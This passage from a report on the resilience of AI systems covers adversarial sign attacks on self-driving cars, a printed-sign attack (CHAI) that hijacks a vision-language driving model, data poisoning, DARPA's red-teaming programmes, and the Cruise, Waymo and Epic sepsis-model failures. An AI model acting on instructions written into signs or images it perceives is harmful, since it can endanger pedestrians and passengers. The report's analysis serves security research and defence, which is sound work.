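To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 stored the sign and its location every time. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car register a false sign has to work only once.

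Suppose that the car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and that an attack succeeds at each with probability x, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m,

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m.

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 3 percent and 97 percent. An attack that succeeds half the time in photographs may therefore almost never work for one purpose but almost always work for the other.

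Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model:

| Attack | Average success across distances | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 attack succeeded almost every time at 20 to 30 metres but only 10 percent of the time at 5 to 10 metres. A car that keeps track of signs between camera frames would probably recognise the sign as it got close.

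But memory cannot be the whole explanation. C1 showed no such memory, yet no attack worked on it, and C2 missed the altered stop signs despite having a memory. Differences between the recognition models must matter too, but outsiders cannot inspect the models.

Memory protects a car against attacks that hide a stop sign, but it also preserves false signs, which might cause sudden braking in a car that acts on signs automatically. For the SIB method, the estimated success rate against a car with memory was 87.6 percent for false signs, nearly twice the rate for hidden ones.

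### Physical tests in 2026

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of a new defence on a printed 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19 percent of its surface. Four ordinary classifiers each judged photographs taken from four distances, and together they got 6 of 16 right. After training with the defence, they got 12 right. However, the farthest photograph was taken from 4.58 metres, where a moving car would have little time to react. The attack also targeted models other than the defended ones, so the test does not show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had a copy of the defended model.

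Comparing the outputs of two models can also reveal an attack. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern from 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the vehicle's object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found the sign, and the disagreement triggered an alarm. Lockstep processors catch wrong calculations in a similar way, but these two models work differently, so they are less likely to share a mistake. However, the pattern targeted only the first model, and an attacker who knew about the second could target both.

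Stickers are visible, so someone may remove them. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used near-infrared light, which cameras can detect but people cannot see. They report high success rates in tests with two signs and 12 classifiers at distances of up to 20 metres. An attacker could switch the light on remotely. These were tests of classifiers, so they do not show whether the memory in a commercial car would defeat the attack.

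The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can distort the distances that an autonomous system estimates from camera images. Such errors could matter more than a misread sign, because a car must judge distances to avoid obstacles that aren't on any map.

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together and may treat words on a sign as an instruction. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes CHAI, an attack that succeeded in 81.8 percent of tests on one such system, DriveLM. In one example, the model chose to turn left across a pedestrian crossing although it had recognised the people on it. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, notes that the researchers used simulations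 and a miniature car, and that the attack does not necessarily endanger existing vehicles yet.

These results don't measure the probability of a crash, because a self-driving car also tracks objects over time, plans a path and often has other sensors, any of which may compensate for a camera error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites one study in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70 percent of the time still failed to affect the full driving system, and another in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Component tests can therefore overstate the danger of some attacks and be roughly accurate for others.

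### Would an attacker choose this method?

The best-known objection comes from within the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to handle missing signs even without an attack.

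Their main target is narrower than it may sound. They criticise defences against tiny, restricted changes to images, and praise work that starts from what real attackers, such as spammers, do. They also object that many defences make a model worse on ordinary images. If a defence loses c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones, it reduces total errors only if the attacked share a of all inputs satisfies

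a > c ÷ (c + g).

In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defended model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time. The share of road signs altered to fool a computer must be far smaller. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and a safety engineer might accept many misread parking signs to avoid one missed stop sign.

In the same paper, however, co-author Ian Goodfellow argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. A bag covers only one sign, while a pattern that transfers could be printed by any number of people and work on every car with the same software. The results for C2 partly support his argument, since two attacks designed on research models worked on a commercial car in every run, but the other 28 combinations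 suggest that such transfer is still rare.

Covering a sign with a bag also fails in some situations where a subtler attack might not. Passers-by may report a covered sign within hours, while a few odd stickers could stay up for weeks. An attacker using invisible light could target a single vehicle and leave no trace. These advantages would matter more to an assassin or a hostile state than to a vandal, so the threat is probably rare but not negligible.

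In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue from cybersecurity that attackers prefer whatever is cheapest and have to get past a whole system rather than one model. They examined web pages from among the about 9,000 that had left a company's phishing detector uncertain in July 2022. The vast majority differed from anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. Of the 88 research papers they reviewed on attacks against machine learning, only three gave a cost in dollars. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes a similar view of software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders can rarely see or query the model.

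This evidence applies well to phishing and spam but less well to cars, because anyone can buy a car and test signs on it in private. An attacker also doesn't need to calculate gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that one could instead try random changes and keep the best, though this takes more attempts. Attacks may also be starting to require less expertise. For *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026), researchers used commercial AI coding tools to write all the code for an attack on a licence-plate reader. They designed the attack for one car, one plate and one open-source program, so a general attack may still be hard to develop.

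Engineers can also use these attacks as stress tests, even if they don't expect anyone to attack the car. Ordinary tests sample the conditions that happen to occur, while an attack searches for the worst case within set limits. If a small sticker defeats a detector, then dirt, graffiti or a shadow might occasionally do so too. These attacks don't show how often that would happen, because they search for patterns that rarely arise by chance.

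The objection about bags does not apply to attacks on training data. Someone who corrupts the images from which a model learns could affect every vehicle that later uses it, without going near a road. However, DARPA's *SABER* describes data poisoning as a theoretical risk for military systems, and a carmaker can reduce the risk with ordinary measures such as controlling who supplies the data.

### The record of real attacks

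Apruzzese and colleagues found no real incident in the AI Incident Database that stemmed from adversarial examples. A partial search of later records, up to July 2026, also found no confirmed case in which such an attack on a safety-critical AI system caused physical harm. The database includes reports on the stop-sign stickers and on a projected-light attack, but they describe research. Its summary for February to April 2026 lists seven incidents under physical autonomy and clinical devices, and attributes them to software assumptions that had physical consequences.

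AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* states that someone manipulated chest X-rays in an AI diagnostic system at a hospital trust in the east of England, and labels the incident confirmed in May 2026. It does not name the trust, and it describes the review of possible harm to patients as still under way. This is too little evidence to count the incident as a confirmed case of physical harm.

Since no cases have been confirmed, such attacks are probably not a common cause of serious accidents today. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence about how dangerous an attempt would be, because nobody knows how many people have tried. If nobody has, we can't infer anything about the success rate from the absence of injuries. Investigators might also miss an attack, because running an altered stop sign would look like an ordinary error by the car unless someone kept the sign and tested it. Apruzzese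 and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic research.

### What DARPA's programmes delivered

DARPA announced its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019, using the altered stop sign as its example. The programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences against broad categories of attack, since existing defences stopped only particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* lists the public results: Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library; APRICOT, a set of images for studying adversarial patches in real scenes; and training materials. The toolbox began outside the programme, and DARPA (2021) says GARD developed it further.

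DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for the GARD programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending. A DARPA official called its defences state of the art and said that some tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. These tools improve testing by making it easier to compare defences and expose weak ones, but they do not provide the general protection that GARD set out to find.

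The successor, SABER, is a 24-month programme to build a team that attacks military AI systems in realistic exercises. It is meant to go beyond laboratory work, where, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges, researchers have demonstrated most attacks with complete control over the data. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER tests self-driving ground vehicles first and drones second, and the programme's manager wants to cover sensors, data links and the surroundings as well as the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team must consider effects on several sensors, which is much harder than fooling one camera.

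Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million SABER contract, but public accounts so far describe plans and contracts rather than results. Civilian carmakers could run similar exercises on a closed track, driving the complete vehicle at normal speed and measuring whether it stops in time. This would be more useful to them than another defence tested only on photographs.

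## Robotaxis: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Experiments with altered signs mostly test one component of a car. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, show how complete vehicles perform in everyday traffic. Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), ran them in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives more than half a million rides a week and has recalled its software several times since December 2025. The published accounts of these incidents do not cite attacks or broken hardware as causes, but the incidents are relevant to resilience because they show how self-driving cars respond to rare situations and whether repairs last.

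### The collision of 2 October 2023

The most detailed public account is a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed it with a California regulator, along with a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct. Neither document is fully independent, because Cruise hired both firms. Cruise also blacked out parts of Exponent's text, and Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two documents into one timeline and advised readers to assume that they present Cruise as favourably as possible.

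At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both accelerated across the junction. A pedestrian stepped into the far crosswalk against her signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

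| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands about 21.5 feet ahead of the Cruise car, which is doing 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
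| 1.78 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started to brake the moment she landed. The car reacted about half a second later, after covering roughly two-thirds of the distance to her. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, since people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to someone landing in their lane.

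Koopman thinks this comparison starts too late. The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. Almost five seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan could meet, but it only checked whether either would get in the way of the Cruise car. The car had also accelerated from about 5 to 13 mph while she was walking across its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 13 mph the car would have needed about half the distance it needed at 18.4 mph.

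### Why the planned safe response did the harm

A self-driving car that cannot continue normally is designed to reach a stable, stopped state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". After a collision, Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is, and a pull-over out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which side was hit and how severe the impact seemed.

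At the moment of impact, the software had an inaccurate position for the pedestrian, partly because the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view. It therefore registered a collision with the side of the car and ordered a pull-over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and should not have moved, but a map error misplaced the lane's edge, so the car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. The software also had trouble recognising her as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its decision to move, because it treated everything the car hit that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

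The Cruise car's fallback relied on the same estimate of the pedestrian's position that had just gone wrong, though a backup should depend as little as possible on whatever has already failed. A much cruder mechanism finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body held back a wheel, and the resulting mismatch between wheel speeds put the car into a "degraded state" that required it to stop. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

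Cruise also had remote contractors in Arizona who could see and hear through the car. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, argues that the car would have avoided the dragging entirely if it had waited for their confirmation before moving.

Waiting has a cost too, because a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. Cruise had already drawn heavy criticism for cars that stranded themselves in traffic. If p is the probability that moving after a collision injures someone, H is the harm in that case and h is the average harm from a short wait, the car should wait whenever

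p × H > h.

After a collision with something that may be a person, the probability p is not tiny and the harm H may be a death, while a minute's delay usually does little harm. The rule is less clear after a scrape with another car on a freeway, where staying stopped may cause a second crash.

### US road oversight and what Cruise lost

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and federal law does not require a regulator to approve a car before it goes on sale. The standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then investigates defects and can order recalls. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving.

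States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises passenger services. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes their powers as overlapping. The city had asked the CPUC to impose safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, but the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved a larger driverless service for Cruise on 10 August 2023, less than two months before the collision.

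By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. In its first briefings to state and federal regulators, the company relied on a video, but poor internet connections interrupted it and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

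The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the immediate suspension of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV objected both to the pull-over, which had increased the risk of further injury, and to Cruise's failure to disclose it. CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* lists the vehicles' performance among the legal grounds, so the suspension was not only for poor communication.

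Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless fleet nationwide, and in November it recalled the software on all 950 driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault in its collision response could lead to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about five million miles in total, and the chance of at least one such crash in that distance is 5 to 39 percent, depending on the rate. A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would average between one and ten such crashes annually, though Cruise's chief executive had called the event extremely rare.

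The penalties were small compared with Cruise's losses. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the utilities commission imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and demanded regular data on mileage, software updates and traffic violations. The criminal fine for the false report was $500,000. The penalties total about $2.1 million, which is roughly what GM lost on Cruise every six hours in the third quarter of 2023, based on The Robot Report's figure of $732 million for the quarter.

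That quarter ended before the collision, so the $732 million is the cost of developing robotaxis, not of the crash. Cruise then cut its workforce by 24 percent, and its chief executive resigned. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. Press reports put GM's spending on the business at more than $10 billion. The crash probably hastened the withdrawal, but it does not account for the whole $10 billion.

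NHTSA closed the federal investigation in January 2025 because Cruise had recalled the software and stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The agency counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries.

### Would research on disturbances have helped?

This case arguably has little to do with disturbances. According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car behaved as designed, and the company then made things worse by hiding what had happened.

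Cruise's conduct after the crash explains much of its collapse. Koopman thinks that the poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, forced the company to shut down its operations. But the injury came from the car's design, which was easy to fix. Within a month Cruise had written an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The crash is therefore good evidence that mishandling a rare event can do grave harm, but it does little to show that preventing that harm required new science.

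The sceptic's distinction between design and resilience is harder to defend. A car can degrade gracefully only if somebody designs and tests its reduced mode. The map error also counts as a fault, even though nothing had broken, and a person thrown into the lane is what Bagchi and colleagues call an unexpected input.

Engineers could have looked for this weakness with existing methods. In a simulator, they could have moved the recorded position of a struck pedestrian by half a metre, corrupted the map, and checked whether the car drove off. After the crash, Cruise examined comparable situations in a three-week review of driving data and simulations. Research could make such tests cheaper and more systematic, particularly for cases where the sensors that trigger a fallback give false readings. But Cruise's priority would have been to run the tests before removing the human safety driver. Koopman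 argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging and perhaps slowed the car before the first impact.

### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo has no single accident comparable to Cruise's. Its difficulty has been that problems return after it announces a repair.

| Problem | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Software update by 17 November 2025, recall in December | Most of the violations under federal review came after the update |
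| Entering floodwater | New weather limits and maps, recall in May 2026 | Two cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo paused service in six cities |
| Entering closed construction zones | Freeway pause in May 2026, recall in June, return to freeways in July | New incursions, a California freeway ban on 11 November and another recall on 19 November |
| Responding wrongly to officers directing traffic | Update completed on 6 November 2026, recall on 19 November | Too recent to judge |

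American law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a federal investigation began in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around such a bus in Atlanta. Atlanta's schools knew of six cases. By 1 December, two weeks after the date Waymo gave for its repair, the company had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, Texas. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop running cars while children were getting on and off buses, and the company refused. The district could not force it to stop, because Texas law leaves the regulation of self-driving cars to the state.

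Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes an earlier case in Austin in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

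The flooding problem became public after an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio at roughly 40 mph on 20 April 2026. According to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles. It tightened its weather limits and thought it could fix the software without interrupting service. By 22 May, after videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, it had suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee.

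Waymo began freeway service in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In April and May 2026, several of its cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in California and Arizona. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a couple whose car sped up through one such zone while police chased it. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It returned to freeways in July and added Austin in September.

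Then three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the company's corrective measures. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the cars may still use surface streets and that Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states.

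On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the first problem, which had caused no collisions or injuries. The second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's signal before something briefly hid the officer from view.

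### When the remote assistant is wrong

A person's mistake caused one of the school-bus violations. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

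Cruise's car moved without human input, whereas Waymo's car requested help and received a wrong answer. Remote assistance is therefore limited by what the assistant can see and how well they judge it. A wrong "yes" delays the passenger for a minute, but a wrong "no" may kill a child. A cautious design would let one assistant keep the car stopped but require two to release it. If each gave a wrong "no" in 1 percent of cases, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 1 of 10,000 cases. The actual gain would be smaller because both would see the same blurry picture.

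Relying on assistants as a backup may work well for one car but fail when a disturbance affects the whole fleet, because there are too few assistants to respond quickly. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company later said that a surge of requests for confirmation had delayed the answers. If 1,000 cars sent requests at once and 50 assistants each handled two a minute, the last car would wait ten minutes.

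Remote staff help when used properly. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit a child who ran into the road from between two cars near a school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries. According to Land Line, the car stopped in its lane, and a remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. Koopman recommends this order, and it seems to have had few drawbacks.

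### Why the repairs did not last

School buses, floods, roadworks and police officers all existed long before Waymo trained its software, so it would be misleading to attribute all of these failures to drift, which is a change after training. The buses in Austin still looked the same, but encounters with them had always made up a small share of all driving.

Floods and freeways are less clear-cut cases. Heavy rain is more common in Houston than in Phoenix, so a company that expands from Phoenix to Houston changes the inputs its cars receive. That counts as covariate shift, even though the company caused it by enlarging its operational domain. A construction zone is the closest of these cases to ordinary drift, because the road no longer matches the map, but roadworks are foreseeable.

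The difference affects which research would help. A drift monitor might detect that a car has entered an unfamiliar region, but it is less likely to help with an occasional school bus of a kind already in the training data. For such cases, developers need to stage many variations, such as buses on hills, in low sun or half hidden by a lorry.

Rare failures also become more frequent as a fleet grows. If a mistake happens once in a million rides, a company that gives 50,000 rides a week will see it about every five months. At Waymo's current 500,000 rides a week, it would happen about every two weeks. A defect that appears regularly in a large fleet can therefore go unnoticed in a small one running the same software.

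Checking a repair is difficult for the same reason. By the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters without a violation are needed to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 leads to a violation. Waymo's citation record since March is encouraging, but its statement does not include the number of buses its cars met, so outsiders cannot tell how good the repair is. Schools were also closed for part of that period, and a car only receives a citation if somebody records the violation.

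Repairs may also fail for the simpler reason that engineers fix the examples they have seen. Cones, barriers, lorries and workers can close a freeway lane in countless arrangements, and software that handles last month's closures may misread the next one. In terms of the resilience phases, Waymo recovers quickly but has had trouble adapting. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the industry should learn collectively from crashes, as aviation does. Sharing recordings of near misses would give every company more examples than it could collect alone, though companies may be reluctant to give them to competitors.

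### Waymo's crash record compared with human drivers

Waymo has a good crash record despite its repeated violations. The company told CBS News in December 2025 that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. Its published data then covered about 127 million driverless miles.

Crashes per mile are a poor way to compare robotaxis with human drivers. Robotaxi companies must report many minor contacts that a human driver would never report to the police, which makes robotaxis look worse. City streets also have different kinds of crashes from rural highways. In a study published in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo tried to account for both problems. They compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on surface streets in the same cities, and adjusted for injury crashes that people do not report.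 They found that the driverless cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or worse. The 85 percent figure has a wide margin of error because such serious crashes are rare.

Independent checks remain limited. The insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers, and found that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. These claims do not depend on how Waymo classifies its crashes, but Waymo researchers took part in this study too. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew. That analysis is independent, but it compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers.

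The data up to January 2025 were also collected before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so they cannot show how safe its freeway driving is. Crash statistics omit dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus when no child is in the way, so a company can have few injury crashes even if its cars repeatedly drive dangerously.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. The recent death rate on American roads is about 1.2 per 100 million vehicle miles. Over 127 million miles, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would cause about 1.5 deaths on average and would have a 22 percent chance of causing none. By the rule of three, it takes about 250 million miles without a death to show that a fleet is no deadlier than average. It would take more miles if the right comparison is with city streets, where speeds are lower and there are fewer deaths per mile.

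The result also depends on which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The human death rate includes everyone killed in any crash, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include that death, even though a safety engineer would learn almost nothing from the crash about how to improve the software.

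### The case against waiting for near-perfect cars

If Waymo's cars do injure far fewer people than human drivers, keeping them off the road also leads to deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, compared allowing self-driving cars as soon as they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. In every one of the hundreds of futures they simulated, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives over the long run, and in many the difference exceeded half a million.

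In a simplified example, self-driving cars take over a tenth of US driving, start out 10 percent safer than people and improve steadily until they are 90 percent safer after ten years. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so human drivers would cause about 4,000 deaths a year in that tenth of driving. The cars are 50 percent safer on average over the decade, so they prevent about 2,000 deaths a year, or 20,000 in total. A country that waits ten years for the better cars prevents none of those deaths, and it may wait longer than planned if the cars need experience on real roads to improve.

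The calculation assumes that regulators know when a car is 10 percent safer. They cannot know this in advance for deaths, because distinguishing a rate of 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles from one of 1.2, at 95 percent confidence, takes about 20 billion miles of driving. If Waymo's half a million weekly trips average five miles each, it drives 130 million miles a year and would need more than 150 years to cover that distance. Regulators therefore have to rely on injury crashes, which are far more common, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

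The argument also depends on steady improvement and continued public acceptance. Cruise had permission to expand, and one badly handled crash ended its service in San Francisco within a month. If early accidents turn the public against robotaxis, releasing them early could delay the benefits. Early release also raises a question of fairness, because a pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi gains nothing from the other accidents its fleet has prevented, and she never agreed to take part.

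But regulators can usually restrict where or when a car drives, instead of releasing it everywhere or banning it. California's order barred Waymo from freeways, where its cars kept driving into work zones, but let it keep operating on surface streets, which supply most of the evidence for its safety. Austin's school district asked for an even smaller restriction, a pause during the hours when children get on and off buses. Under such limits, the cars can still save most of the lives that Kalra and Groves hope to save, and a company can get the limits lifted by showing that its repair works.

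## Hospitals: a sepsis alarm under changed conditions and an updated surgical device

Hospital software can face new conditions even when it stays in the same hospital, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, supplied hospitals with a sepsis alarm that did badly in an independent test and then produced many more alerts when COVID-19 arrived. In a separate case, a company added machine learning to a navigation system for sinus surgery. Reports of injuries followed, though nobody has shown that the AI caused them.

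### The first sepsis model and its 2021 test

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality, so an alarm that gives even an hour's warning could save lives.

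Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model added up weighted facts about a patient and converted the total into a risk score, which it updated every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked these scores against the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the published totals work out as follows:

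| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its alerts were true. Even the true alerts were often redundant, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged. The hospital would therefore have had about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

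Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Its developers took their cases from billing codes and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as a predictor. A model like this can look accurate in the developer's own test while giving doctors little new information.

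Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that the Michigan team had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false positives, and that the company's system had helped to save thousands of lives. Epic pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4 percent reduction in deaths from sepsis. The point about the threshold only partly answers the criticism, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but made the model miss more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. The South Carolina result is more relevant to patients, though the reduction in deaths may have had other causes.

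All the Michigan data came from before the pandemic. The model performed poorly there under ordinary conditions, so there was no change for a monitor to detect. Testing the model on the hospital's own patients before launch would have revealed the problem.

### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the Michigan hospital switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses had reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later examined whether the number of alerts had risen. They counted alerts in four health systems, at most one per patient per day, and aligned the timelines by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

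| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

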